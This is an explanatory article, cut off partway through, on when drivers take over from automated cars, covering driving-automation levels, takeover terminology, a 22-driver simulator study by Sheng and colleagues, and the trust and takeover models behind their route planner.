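# When Drivers Take Over from Automated Cars: Pedestrian, Obstacle and Truck Incidents in Simulator Studies

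## What does it mean to take over from an automated car?

In a takeover, a driver switches a car from automated to manual control. Cars that can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves have become common, but almost all of them still need a person in the driver's seat, who has to judge at each hazard whether to step in. Braking for a pedestrian when the car was about to stop anyway makes the ride slightly less comfortable, but failing to step in when the car has not detected the pedestrian can be fatal.

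Researchers study this choice mostly in driving simulators, where every participant can face the same hazard and nobody can get hurt. In one experiment, which the University of Virginia ran with Toyota, drivers took over most often for a pedestrian, less often for an obstacle and never for an oncoming truck. That order is odd if drivers simply respond to danger. Explaining it requires careful wording, because several terms in the research sound alike but refer to different measures.

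### What the driver must do at Level 2 and at Level 3

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard usually called J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (no lasting automation) to 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). The levels describe how driving is divided between car and person, not how well the car does its share. According to the engineering blog Safe Autonomy (2021), J3016 is not a safety standard, and a Level 2 or Level 3 car that meets only the standard's minimum requirements is unlikely to be safe.

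At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road throughout. In the standard's terms, that person is still driving, even with both feet off the pedals, according to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a US public-education campaign. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety regulator, summarizes the driver's role as "You drive, you monitor." The driver must watch constantly to catch errors, because the automation may miss an object, or detect it and respond wrongly. The driver can take back control at any time, since a Level 2 system disengages immediately on request, according to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's digest of the levels.

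FleetPoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* classes Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as Level 2 despite its name, because it needs the driver's continuous attention. Mercedes-Benz plans to bring hands-free motorway driving at up to 130 km/h to Germany at the end of 2026, but the company says drivers must always be ready to take over (Ashby, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*).

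At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car does all the driving within set limits of road, speed and weather, and the driver may look away from the road, for instance to watch a film. The driver must stay available and take back control when the car signals. They must also respond to vehicle faults, such as a broken suspension part, even without a signal.

Level 3 cars are scarce in 2026. In January Mercedes-Benz paused Drive Pilot, which Dnistran, in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, describes as the only system of its kind in the United States. BMW then dropped its version from the new 7 Series, citing weak demand, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. The best current example is the Chinese Arcfox Alpha S. Beijing issued the first Level 3 licence plates to three of these cars in December 2025. The car can drive itself in a single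 lane at up to 80 km/h on named stretches of three expressways, and its software blocks the function everywhere else, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Issues First Batch of L3 Dedicated License Plates* (2025). The maker planned to let the public book trials from the second quarter of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *BAIC Arcfox Alpha S L3 Edition Begins Road Trial Operations*. Volkswagen began testing its Level 3 system on public roads in China only in October and aims to have it ready by 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *Volkswagen begins Level 3 autonomous driving road tests in east China* (2026).

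In 2026, nearly everyone who has to decide whether to take over from an automated car on a public road is driving a Level 2 car, while many simulator experiments use a Level 3 car that few of their participants could buy.

### Whether, how fast and how well

A car under automated control is travelling at 50 km/h towards a zebra crossing 55 metres ahead, about four seconds away, where a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. A researcher could record whether the driver takes over, how long she needs, and how well she drives once she has control. Most takeover research concerns how quickly and how well drivers take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how long drivers need, how long cars give them and how the takeover turns out. It defines takeover time as the interval from the car's request to the driver's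 first conscious input, which researchers usually detect when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves past 10% of its travel.

That definition measures time from a request to take over. If the car gives no signal as it nears the crossing, there is no agreed moment to start timing, and if the driver leaves the car in control, there is no takeover to time. Researchers can therefore measure takeover time and driving quality only for drivers who took over.

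A request also settles most of the decision in advance, since the car is about to stop driving and the driver has to take over. An experiment built around requests can therefore show a lot about how warnings and time pressure change a driver's response, but little about when she would have stepped in unprompted. Conversely, a high share of takeovers at the crossing is no evidence that the drivers braked in time. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) also lists the intention to take over, the response time and the quality of control as separate things for a model to predict.

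The Virginia experiment measured whether drivers decided to take over. Researchers usually measure this decision by *takeover likelihood*, which is the share of drivers who take over at a given incident, or the share of encounters with that incident in which a driver takes over. An *incident* is any road event that the car must handle, such as a pedestrian at a crossing, a blocked lane or an oncoming truck.

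### The terms, at a zebra crossing

Deciding whether to take over is hard because the driver has little time to see whether the car will brake by itself. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres a second. A fairly gentle stop, at 3.5 metres per second squared, takes 28 metres, so a car that has detected the pedestrian can wait until two seconds before it reaches the crossing to begin braking. An emergency stop, at 8 metres per second squared, takes 12 metres. The driver has about 1.1 seconds between the last point for a gentle stop and the last point for an emergency stop. In that time she must notice that the car is not slowing, move her foot and press hard. If she wants more margin, she has to act while the car may still be about to brake by itself.

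If she brakes without any signal from the car, that is a *driver-initiated takeover*. If a Level 3 car instead reaches a limit of its system, for example because roadworks hide the lane markings before the crossing, it sounds a chime and displays a message that she must resume control. That signal is a *takeover request*. In a *silent failure*, the car makes an error or reaches its limit without warning. Here, it fails to detect the pedestrian and holds 50 km/h while the dashboard looks normal. For the first two seconds, this looks the same to the driver as a car that is working properly but brakes late.

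*Trust* is a driver's attitude that the automation will do its job in an uncertain situation. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), a simulator study of Level 3 driving, measured trust in the most common way, with a rating. Eight times in each drive of about 15 minutes, a voice over the intercom asked participants how much they trusted the system at that moment, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). A single question cannot show why participants gave their answers, but unlike a long questionnaire, it is short enough to repeat while the car is moving.

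*Reliance* is whether the driver leaves the automation on, watches it or takes over. Ebinger and colleagues measured it in two ways. Participants could switch the automation off whenever they thought it necessary, and the simulator logged each time they did. Eye-tracking glasses recorded how they divided their gaze between the road and a tablet playing YouTube videos.

Trust and reliance often rise and fall together, but neither can be used as a measure of the other. A driver who trusts the car completely may still brake at a crossing because she likes to stop early for pedestrians. Another may distrust the car but leave the automation on, out of curiosity or because the experimenter seemed to want that. Feng adds readiness as a further quantity, since a person can willingly hand over the driving and then be unfit to take it back.

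Ebinger and colleagues follow an international standard on machine safety in defining risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Severity* is how much harm would follow if the incident went badly. It is very high for a pedestrian struck at 50 km/h and close to nil for an empty cardboard box on the same crossing. *Perceived risk* is the driver's own sense, at that moment, of how likely and how bad a crash is. It can be much higher or lower than the actual risk. A driver whose car has stopped at this crossing a hundred times may perceive almost no risk, even though a crash would hurt a pedestrian there just as badly.

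*Difficulty* is how hard the incident is to handle, and it should be stated separately for the automation and the driver. The pedestrian at the kerb is easy for the driver, who only has to brake, but can be hard for the automation, which has to predict whether a standing person will step out. If the pedestrian crosses in the dark wearing black, the incident may be harder for the driver than for the automation, because a car with radar can detect a figure that the driver doesn't see. Replacing the pedestrian with a truck changes severity and both kinds of difficulty at once, so from a difference in takeovers alone we can't tell which of these changes affected the drivers.

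### Three ways to stage the choice

In the cheapest set-up, the participant watches a video shot or animated from the driver's seat and says whether she would take over. Researchers can run this online with hundreds of people. The participant feels no motion, and her answer changes nothing, because the clip does not show whether the pedestrian is hit. She also has nothing to lose by answering carelessly. The method measures intention, and Feng distinguishes what people intend to delegate from what they actually do with the automation.

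A desktop simulator adds a steering wheel and pedals, so the participant can slow the car on the screen by braking, and she sees the collision if the automation fails and she does nothing. She still can't feel the car move. At a real crossing, the first sign that the car has detected the pedestrian is often a slight forward pull as it begins to slow. In the simulator, she has to notice the slowing from the speedometer or from the scene moving past more slowly, so she may well take over from a car that is already braking.

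A moving-base simulator puts the driver's seat, or a whole car cabin, on a platform that tilts and slides. It can reproduce the onset of braking convincingly, but it can only imitate sustained braking by leaning forward so that gravity pulls the driver towards the windscreen. Matching even the gentle stop at the crossing would take a lean of about 20 degrees, and designers generally settle for a weaker pull.

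Even an elaborate simulator doesn't put anyone's life at risk, so researchers often use money to give participants something to lose. Before a drive in heavy rain and poor visibility, Ebinger and colleagues told participants that half of their fee depended on how well they drove, and afterwards paid everyone in full. Losing half a fee is much less frightening than killing someone, and it is hard to say which way this difference biases the results. Participants who feel no danger may leave the automation on when they would have braked in real traffic, or they may take over more often because a needless takeover has no consequences and gives them something to do. Liang and colleagues warn that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators, and there is no obvious reason to expect decisions about whether to take over to match any better.

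### How to calculate takeover likelihood

Suppose 11 drivers meet the pedestrian at the crossing and 4 of them take over. The takeover likelihood is 4/11, or 36%. If one more driver had taken over, it would be 45%. One participant's poor sleep can therefore shift the result by 9 percentage points, as much as the effect many studies report.

Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range that a standard formula (here Wilson's) gives for the true share among all such drivers. For 4 out of 11 drivers, it runs from about 15% to 65%. A result of zero is also uncertain. If 24% of all such drivers would take over in a given incident, a group of 11 would still produce no takeovers about one time in twenty.

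Repeated encounters make the sample look larger than it is. If the same 11 drivers each pass three crossings and take over in 12 of the 33 encounters, the takeover rate is again 36%. Those 12 takeovers could come from 4 cautious drivers who braked every time, or from nearly all the drivers braking about once. These are very different findings about drivers, and in the first case the 33 encounters provide hardly more information than 11 would.

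The denominator also needs checking, because a driver who took over at an earlier incident and has not switched the automation back on cannot take over at the crossing. If 3 of the 11 were already driving by hand, the share is 4 out of 8, or 50%. Some studies report no share. Ebinger and colleagues give the average number of takeovers per drive, which can be used to compare a drive in rain with a drive in sunshine, but not to work out what fraction of drivers took over at any one event.

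## What did drivers do at a pedestrian, an obstacle and an oncoming truck?

In the Virginia experiment, Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues wanted navigation software to take into account how much a driver trusts the car. They built two versions of a route planner, used each to choose a route, and compared the routes with drivers in a simulator. The data on who took over, and at which incident, are a by-product of that comparison. The team reported the experiment in *Trust-Based Route Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2021) and discussed it at greater length in a journal article, *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2022).

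The ranking of pedestrian, obstacle and truck held on both routes, and none of the 22 drivers took over at the truck.

### The drivers, the car and the alarm

Sheng and colleagues recruited the 22 drivers from the university community. Their average age was 23.7, and about a third were women. Each had a driving licence and at least a year's experience, and received a $20 gift card for finishing. After five minutes of training, each participant drove once and then answered seven survey questions. The session took about 40 minutes.

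The moving-base simulator had a seat, doors, a seat belt, pedals and a steering wheel with two buttons. The left button lowered the driver's trust rating by a point and the right one raised it, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers asked participants to update the rating periodically during the drive. Pressing both buttons at once switched between automated and manual driving. Sheng and colleagues describe no other way to take over, so their takeover counts cover deliberate switches and may miss drivers who only braked.

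Each drive started under automated control. As the car neared an incident, it sounded an alarm and showed the type of incident on the display. Drivers could leave the car in control or take over, and they could also take over at any other time. Anyone who took over had to switch the automation back on after passing the incident. Every driver could therefore take over at every incident, so 11 is the right denominator for each incident on each route.

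The alarm announced the incident without instructing the driver to do anything, so it was not a takeover request and the takeovers were driver-initiated. But these drivers knew more than they would have on an ordinary road. In the zebra-crossing example, the driver couldn't tell whether the car had detected the pedestrian. These drivers knew from the alarm and text that it had, and they could see on the display what the car was doing. The car never failed without warning. A driver who still took over at the pedestrian must have doubted that the car would stop in time, preferred to brake herself, or not had time to take in the display.

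The alarm probably also made drivers more trusting. *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2019) measured trust on the same simulator with 19 students, who each made 16 three-minute drives past a pedestrian, an obstacle, a slow cyclist and an oncoming truck. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.51 when the alarm sounded at every incident and 3.18 when it never sounded. Participants lowered their rating within ten seconds of an incident on 67% of the drives without alarms and 51% of the drives with them. This earlier paper gave no takeover counts, so it can't show whether drivers also took over more without the alarm.

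Sheng and colleagues do not report how fast the car was going or how long before each incident the alarm sounded. Both strongly affect whether a driver has time to wait and see.

### What the car had to do

For the pedestrian, the car had to stop before the crosswalk and wait until the person had crossed. For the obstacle, it had to change lanes. For the oncoming truck, it only had to stay in its lane while the truck passed in the next one.

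Sheng and colleagues designed the experiment so that the car handled every pedestrian, obstacle and oncoming truck safely, but they did not tell the participants. No takeover was therefore needed for safety, though drivers could not know this in advance. Because nobody saw the car make a mistake, the experiment can't show how drivers behave after one.

The simulated car fits neither Level 2 nor Level 3 neatly. The researchers wanted drivers to be able to read or use a phone, as at Level 3, but the car never reached a limit and so never issued a takeover request. The results are best read as describing people who supervise a competent car that points out each hazard.

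### The same incidents in a different order

The researchers randomly assigned half of the drivers to each route. Sheng and colleagues call the routes "trust-based" and "trust-free", after the two versions of the planner. These labels are easy to misread, since drivers on both routes had some trust in the car and rated it in the same way. Both routes contained the same four stretches of road, and Sheng and colleagues describe the order of incidents as the main difference, so it is clearer to name the routes by their first incident.

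| Stretch of road | Truck-first route ("trust-based") | Average trust | Pedestrian-first route ("trust-free") | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oncoming truck | Rose | Pedestrian | Fell sharply |
| 2 | Empty road | Rose | Empty road | Rose slowly |
| 3 | Obstacle | Fell | Obstacle | Rose slowly |
| 4 | Pedestrian | Fell further | Oncoming truck | Rose slowly |

Only the pedestrian and the truck swapped places between the two routes, so comparing the routes tests whether it matters if drivers meet the pedestrian at the start or at the end.

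Drivers took over more often on the route where the pedestrian came first. On both routes, they took over most often for the pedestrian, less often for the obstacle, and never for the truck. Sheng and colleagues show the shares in a bar chart without giving percentages in the text, so the ranking is more reliable than any estimate of the gaps between incidents.

The two orders help to rule out the explanation that drivers take over at whatever comes first because they don't know the car yet. On the pedestrian-first route, coming first could have added to the pedestrian's takeovers. But on the truck-first route the pedestrian came last, after drivers had ridden past a truck and an obstacle without trouble, and it still drew more takeovers than the obstacle. The truck is clearer evidence, because it was the first incident on that route and all 11 drivers left the unfamiliar car in control.

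The argument is weaker for the pedestrian than for the truck, because average trust on the truck-first route was already falling by the time the pedestrian appeared. Dealing with the obstacle just before may have made those drivers warier, which could explain some of their takeovers at the pedestrian. The obstacle came third on both routes in this experiment. An experiment in which some drivers met it first and others met it last could separate these effects.

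### Trust during the drive and opinions after it

Average trust fell at the pedestrian on both routes and at the obstacle on the truck-first route, although the car had done nothing wrong at any of these points. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the harder and riskier incidents lowered trust. This fits the pedestrian well but the obstacle less well, since trust rose slowly through the obstacle stretch on the other route. The difference may be due to how much drivers trusted the car beforehand. Drivers who had met the pedestrian first already had low trust, which left room for it to recover, while drivers who had seen only a passing truck and an empty road had little reason to doubt the car until it had to change lanes.

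The 2019 experiment supports the finding that trust rises on an empty road. In it, Sheng and colleagues found half-minute stretches of automated driving with no incident in 275 of the drives. Participants raised their trust rating in the middle of such a stretch on 86 drives and lowered it on 51. Trust seems to build up when nothing happens, which is slightly worrying because an empty road provides little evidence about how the car will handle a pedestrian.

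After the drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The truck-first group answered more favorably on nearly all of them. They were more confident that the car would get them to the destination safely and that they could depend on its reliability. They had fewer concerns about using it on that route, found the route easier to drive, and thought it was closer to how they would like to drive. They also found it easier to take over, although both groups had the same two buttons and the truck-first group had used them less. The answers were around neutral only on whether the route was dangerous.

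The car performed identically in both groups, so these answers make more sense as the result of a general impression than as judgements of the car. That impression seems to have affected every answer, including the one about the buttons, and to have formed early. The truck-first drivers filled in the survey just after the pedestrian, when their trust had been falling for two stretches, and they were still the more satisfied group.

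Chance could also produce much of this pattern. Only 22 people were randomly assigned, so a few more sceptics may have landed in the pedestrian-first group, and sceptics would take over more and give lower trust ratings and worse survey answers. Sheng and colleagues report only one significance test, on a score. They report none for the survey or the trust curves, though they draw 95% confidence bands around the curves.

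### A score that counts takeovers

To compare the routes, Sheng and colleagues added up each driver's points for each stretch of road. The planners had chosen the routes using the same points.

| Stretch of road | Car handles it | Car fails | Driver takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 3 | −9 | 0 |
| Obstacle | 2 | −6 | 0 |
| Oncoming truck | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty road | 5 | – | – |

The researchers based the points for success on how difficult they thought each incident was for the car, and the penalties for failure on how severe they thought the result would be. Manual driving earns no points, because they wanted to favour routes on which the driver could enjoy doing something else.

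Since the car never failed, the penalties never entered anybody's total. A driver who left the car in control throughout earned 5 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 11 points. One who took over only at the pedestrian lost those 3 points and earned 8. Taking over only at the obstacle gave 9, and taking over at both gave 6. Nobody took over at the truck, so no other totals were possible. In general, writing *p*, *o* and *t* for 1 if the driver took over at the pedestrian, obstacle or truck and 0 if she did not:

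score = 11 − 3*p* − 2*o* − *t*

The score is thus a count of takeovers, with a takeover at the pedestrian weighted one and a half times as much as one at the obstacle. It doesn't measure how well the driver handled the incident, so a driver who took over and stopped smoothly would get the same score of zero as one who took over and hit the pedestrian.

As hypothesized, drivers on the truck-first route scored higher. Sheng and colleagues tested the difference with an analysis of variance, which compares the spread between the groups with the spread inside them, and obtained F(1, 20) = 9.14. If the routes made no difference, a value at least that large would occur less than 1% of the time. For two groups of 11, it corresponds to a gap of about 1.3 standard deviations between the average scores, which is a large effect.

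Suppose, as an invented example, that on the truck-first route 3 of the 11 drivers took over at the pedestrian and 1 of those 3 also took over at the obstacle, while on the pedestrian-first route 9 took over at the pedestrian and 5 of those 9 also took over at the obstacle. These counts would give an F of about 9.0. Other combinations would come equally close to the published value, so the actual counts can't be worked out from it, but the difference between the routes must have been roughly this large.

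The test therefore reflects only who took over. It is decent evidence that one group took over more than the other, most likely because of the order of the incidents. It is not evidence of whether the drivers were safer or more satisfied, although Sheng and colleagues describe the points as designed to promote safety and satisfaction. The survey is the experiment's only independent evidence on satisfaction, and there is none on safety because the car would have handled every incident anyway.

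The table gives a failure at the truck a penalty of 0 points, as if it did no harm. That looks wrong for the table's purpose, because a driver who drifted into the path of an oncoming truck could easily die. The researchers may have thought such a failure too unlikely to matter, but they don't explain the number. The penalty had no effect on the scores, but it matters when they describe the pedestrian as the riskiest incident and the truck as the least risky, because that description mixes how bad a crash would be with how likely it is.

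### How far 22 drivers can be trusted

The most striking result is that none of the 22 drivers took over at the truck, but with so few drivers the true share could still be as high as about 13%. The experiment is good evidence that takeovers at a truck in the next lane are uncommon among drivers like these, but it doesn't rule them out. If one driver in eight did take over, there would be many takeovers on a two-lane road with steady traffic.

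Only drivers who took over at either the pedestrian or the obstacle, but not both, help to rank the two incidents. A standard test would need at least six such drivers, all of whom took over at the same one of the two, to reach the usual 5% threshold. Sheng and colleagues don't report how many there were, but they do report that both groups produced the same order. If the two incidents were equal and their position on the route made no difference, that would happen at most about one time in four, so the agreement between the routes is encouraging but not strong evidence.

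Comparing takeover likelihoods between groups takes many more people. If 50% of drivers took over in one condition and 30% in the other, the difference would matter to carmakers, but a study would need about 93 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold. With 11 in each group, the chance would be only about 15%. The effect of the route was large enough to show up anyway, but significant results from small samples tend to exaggerate the effect, so a repeat with more drivers would probably find a smaller one.

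The participants were mostly people in their early twenties at one American university, so recruiting more of the same kind would not solve the age problem. Sheng and colleagues noted that their 2019 sample consisted mainly of students with engineering backgrounds, and that a more varied group would allow more general conclusions. Women in that sample gave lower trust ratings than men, 3.24 against 3.64 out of 5. Women made up about 63% of the participants in 2019 but 32% in the later experiment, so the mix of participants could plausibly affect the level of trust, and with it the number of takeovers. I expect such a shift to change the ranking of the incidents less than any particular percentage.

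Sheng and colleagues list different limitations in their 2022 article. They tried only three types of incident and one small map, and they add that further experiments with human drivers would be costly and slow.

### The explanation on offer

Sheng and colleagues explain the ranking in a single sentence, suggesting that drivers may be more likely to take over at incidents that are harder to handle or could do more damage. They appropriately call this "a possible explanation", but their summary of results a page later states more firmly that "riskier incidents led to higher takeover likelihood".

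The experiment can't support the bolder version of the explanation, because it doesn't separate difficulty from severity. The researchers ranked the pedestrian as both the hardest incident for the car and the one with the worst outcome, and they ranked the truck last on both. Nobody asked the drivers how hard or how dangerous each incident looked. However, the ranking agrees with what 100 people said they would do after watching online videos of the same kinds of incident, which makes it less likely that the simulator result, from only 22 people, was due to chance.

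The incidents also differ in how much there is for a driver to do. A driver can brake for the pedestrian and steer around the obstacle. When the truck approached, a driver who took over would have had to keep the car in its lane, which it was already doing.

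## How can a model predict takeovers from trust and incident type?

The route planner needed a forecast of where drivers would take over before any of the 22 drivers used the simulator. Sheng and colleagues built that forecast from the online study of 100 people whose answers later matched the simulator ranking. They fitted one equation for how trust changes after each incident and another for how likely a driver is to take over at a given level of trust. Both can be worked through by hand. The second gives a minimum takeover likelihood at the truck, which the simulator results contradict.

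### Nine rounds of video

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They had to read English fluently and have an approval rate above 95%, and the study included questions to check that they were paying attention.

Each participant first rated her trust in automated vehicles from 1 to 7. She then went through nine rounds in random order, three for each type of incident. In each round, a clip filmed from the driver's seat showed the car approaching the incident, and she said whether she would take over. The next clip showed the car handling the incident if she had left it in control, or the car under manual control if she had taken over. She then answered four questions on the same scale: how well she could predict the car's behavior, how much she could count on it, how much faith she had that it would cope with similar incidents, and how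 much she trusted it overall. The researchers adapted these questions from a questionnaire that Bonnie Muir wrote for people who supervise automatic controllers, and averaged the four answers into one trust rating.

The study collected 900 stated choices, 300 for each type of incident, each with a trust rating given just before it. The obstacle in these clips was a stopped truck, which is much more dangerous to hit than a cardboard box.

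No clip showed a crash or a near-crash. In 2021, Sheng and colleagues explained that they assumed the car could handle every incident. In their 2022 article, they instead cited the university's ethics rules, because such clips might upset some participants. Participants didn't know in advance that the car would never fail, but anyone who never took over saw it handle all nine incidents. The data therefore don't show how trust responds to a failure.

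### How trust changes after an incident

The trust equation is linear:

next trust = *α* × present trust + *β* + random noise

The researchers estimated a separate *α* and *β* for each of the six combinations of incident and choice. As an invented example, suppose that *α* is 0.9 and *β* is 0.7 for drivers who leave the car in control at the obstacle. A driver whose trust is 4 moves to 4.3 on average, and one whose trust is 6 moves to 6.1. If *α* is the same after a takeover but *β* is 0.3, the driver at 4 falls to 3.9 on average. A second noise term accounts for errors in how people report their trust.

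In the fitted equations, trust tended to rise when participants left the car in control and to stay level or fall when they took over. This is likely because participants who left the car in control saw it succeed, while those who took over saw a clip of manual driving and learned nothing about the car. The participants who left the car in control may also have already been coming to trust it more, and the fit can't separate these two explanations.

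Both equations come from research on robots. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people clear a table with a robot arm. The robot reached for one object at a time, and the person either let it continue or picked up the object herself. Their study, unlike the car study, included a session in which the robot often failed. Trust fell after failures, and fell further when it had been higher beforehand. The car planner also allows for failures, but Sheng and colleagues could only assume that trust might drop after one.

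The equation also uses only the present level of trust, so it gives the same forecast for a driver whose trust has been at 2 for the whole trip and for one whose trust has just dropped from 6 to 2. Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, reused the equations with 21 new simulator drivers and observed that trust was hard to rebuild once it had stayed low for a long time, an effect the equations cannot represent.

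### From belief to takeover

The simpler of the two takeover formulas, which Sheng and colleagues call trust-free, is:

P(no takeover) = S(*b* × *r*<sub>success</sub> + (1 − *b*) × *r*<sub>failure</sub>)

Here *b* is the driver's belief, from 0 to 1, that the car will handle the incident safely. The two *r* values come from the planner's reward table and are 3 and −9 for the pedestrian, 2 and −6 for the obstacle, and 1 and 0 for the truck. The expression in brackets is the driver's expected points if she leaves the car in control. Taking over always earns 0.

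S is the sigmoid function, S(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>), which turns any number into a probability. S(0) is 0.5, S(3) is about 0.95 and S(−3) is about 0.05. When leaving the car in control is worth as much as taking over, the formula gives each choice a probability of 0.5, and the probabilities shift gradually as one option becomes better. A driver who always chose the option worth more points would switch abruptly from one choice to the other.

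A driver who thinks the car is as likely to fail as to succeed has a *b* of 0.5. At the pedestrian, she can expect 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−9) = −3 points, which gives a 95% chance that she takes over. The corresponding figures are −2 points and 88% at the obstacle, and +0.5 points and 38% at the truck. These percentages, and the others in this section that come from the formula, are calculated from the published equation and are not reported by Sheng and colleagues.

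In the trust-free formula, *b* is a fixed number for each type of incident. In the trust-based version it depends on the trust rating:

*b* = S(*κ* × trust + *λ*)

The researchers fitted *κ* and *λ* separately for each type of incident. They plot the curves but don't report the coefficients, so this example uses invented values. If *κ* = 0.5 and *λ* = −1, a driver with a trust of 2 has a belief of 0.5 and a 95% likelihood of taking over in the pedestrian incident. At a trust of 4, her belief is 0.73 and the likelihood drops to 56%. At a trust of 6, the likelihood is 17%.

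As trust rises, the fitted curves fall in the same way, and both versions rank the pedestrian first, the obstacle second and the truck last.

### Where the ranking comes from

If a driver has the same belief in the car at all three incidents, the order depends on how strong that belief is. The pedestrian's penalty is the largest, but that is not enough to produce the ranking.

| Belief that the car will cope | Takeover at pedestrian | Takeover at obstacle | Takeover at truck |
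|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 88% | 38% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 50% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 23% | 29% |
| 1 | 5% | 12% | 27% |

Above a belief of 0.75, the takeover formula predicts more takeovers for the obstacle than for the pedestrian. Above about 0.86, it predicts the most for the truck and the fewest for the pedestrian, the reverse of what the simulator drivers did. This happens because a confident driver cares little about the penalty and mostly about the reward for leaving the car in control. That reward is larger for harder incidents, at 3 points for the pedestrian and only 1 for the truck, so the extra points discourage takeovers.

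The ranking in the fitted curves must therefore come partly from the beliefs, which the researchers estimated from the choices. Suppose that 60% of participants had taken over at the pedestrian. The trust-free formula reproduces that share if *b* is 0.72. Had the researchers set the penalty for hitting a pedestrian at −3 instead of −9, *b* would have been 0.43. Both versions fit the choices equally well, but the typical participant is fairly confident in the car in the first and expects it to fail more often than not in the second. The fitted belief is whatever number makes the researchers' chosen points agree with the data, not a measurement of what participants believed.

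Chen and colleagues had better grounds for using points this way, because they told participants the points for each object before the task. Sheng and colleagues describe no such briefing, so their participants presumably did not think hitting a pedestrian was one and a half times as bad as hitting a stopped truck.

### Too many takeovers at the truck

At the truck, success earns 1 point and failure loses none, so the expression in brackets equals *b*. Because *b* lies between 0 and 1, the predicted takeover likelihood lies between 27% and 50%. The model therefore predicts that even drivers who are certain the car will pass the truck safely will take over about a quarter of the time.

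None of the 22 simulator drivers took over. If each had a 27% chance of doing so, this would happen in about one in a thousand experiments. The trust-based version doesn't help, because trust affects the outcome only through *b*. The simulator drivers had an alarm and a display that the online study may have lacked, and people who only say what they would do face no consequences for taking over. The formula might therefore describe the online answers reasonably well but still be wrong about what drivers do.

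The odd penalty of 0 for a failure at the truck probably comes from the table-clearing study. Chen and colleagues gave 1 point when the robot moved a plastic water bottle and 0 when it dropped one, since the bottles were sealed and the person could pick them up. The fish can scored 2 for a success and −4 for a failure, and the wine glass 3 and −9. Five of these six numbers also appear in the car study, where the pedestrian corresponds to the glass and the oncoming truck to the bottle. Sheng and colleagues cite the robot study as an inspiration, but the origin of the penalty is inferred from the numbers.

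Giving the truck a realistic penalty would make the prediction worse. With a penalty of −9, a driver who is 90% sure of the car would have a 50% chance of taking over. The formula gives drivers no reason to leave the car alone when they can do nothing useful. If it subtracted 2 points for taking over, to reflect the effort of pressing the buttons and steering, the lowest predicted chance of a takeover at the truck would drop to about 5%. At that rate, a group of 22 drivers would have no takeovers about one time in three. This change would also lower the predictions for the other two incidents, so the researchers would have to fit all the beliefs again.

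### How much trust improves the fit

The researchers compared the two versions by their log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigned to the participants' choices. These logarithms are negative, and a total closer to zero means a better fit. The log-likelihood was −446.83 for the formula without trust and −359.37 for the one with trust.

If these totals cover all 900 choices and nothing else, the trust-based formula gave the actual choice an average probability of about 0.67 (a geometric mean), compared with 0.61 for the trust-free formula. Random guessing would give 0.5, or a log-likelihood of −624. Knowing how much someone trusts the car helps predict their choice, but the formula still leaves much of the behavior unexplained.

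A model with more parameters nearly always fits the data it was built on better. The trust-based formula has about four extra parameters, because it uses two coefficients for each type of incident instead of one belief and adds a term for noise in the ratings. Under Akaike's criterion, a common rule of thumb, each extra parameter should raise the log-likelihood by at least one unit. The gain here is 87, which is too large for the extra parameters alone to explain.

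The repeated answers from the same people are a bigger problem. Counting each person's nine answers as one, which is a harsh correction, would cut the gain to about 10. That would still pass the rule of thumb.

It is less clear that the gain comes from trust. The trust-free formula treats all 100 participants as identical, so any measure that separates cautious people from relaxed ones will improve on it. If someone takes over in all nine rounds and rates her trust at 2 throughout, her ratings will improve the trust-based formula's fit, even if she would have taken over every time at any level of trust. A fairer comparison would give each participant her own general tendency to take over, then test whether changes in her trust rating improve the predictions. Another useful test would be to fit both formulas to 80 of the participants and predict the choices of the other 20. Sheng and colleagues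 report neither test, so their results show only how well the formulas fit the data they were fitted to.

Trust improved the fit far less in the table-clearing study. Chen and colleagues, with 222 usable participants, obtained a log-likelihood of −153.37 with trust and −156.40 without it. They read this as support for including trust, but a gain of 3 units is only about enough to offset three or four extra parameters under Akaike's criterion. Part of the reason may be that three of the five objects were bottles, which people had little reason to pick up themselves even if they didn't trust the robot. This suggests that the much larger gain in the car study doesn't follow from the form of the equations and should be tested again with other participants.

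### How the planner chose a route

The planner is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical description of a series of choices in which one relevant quantity is hidden. Here the driver's trust is hidden, and the car's position and the incident ahead are known. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state.

The map has eleven places, A to K, with three roads out of the starting point A and at most one incident on each stretch. Sheng and colleagues assumed that the car knows which incident lies ahead, for instance from a traffic app. Choosing a route then takes these steps:

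1. The planner starts with a probability for each level of trust from 1 to 7.
2. For each road it could take next, the takeover formula gives the chance that a driver at each of those levels takes over at the incident there.
3. Multiplying the chance of no takeover by the points for success gives the expected points for that stretch. An empty road gives 5 points.
4. The trust equation updates the probabilities, mostly upward if the driver leaves the car in control and level or downward if she takes over.
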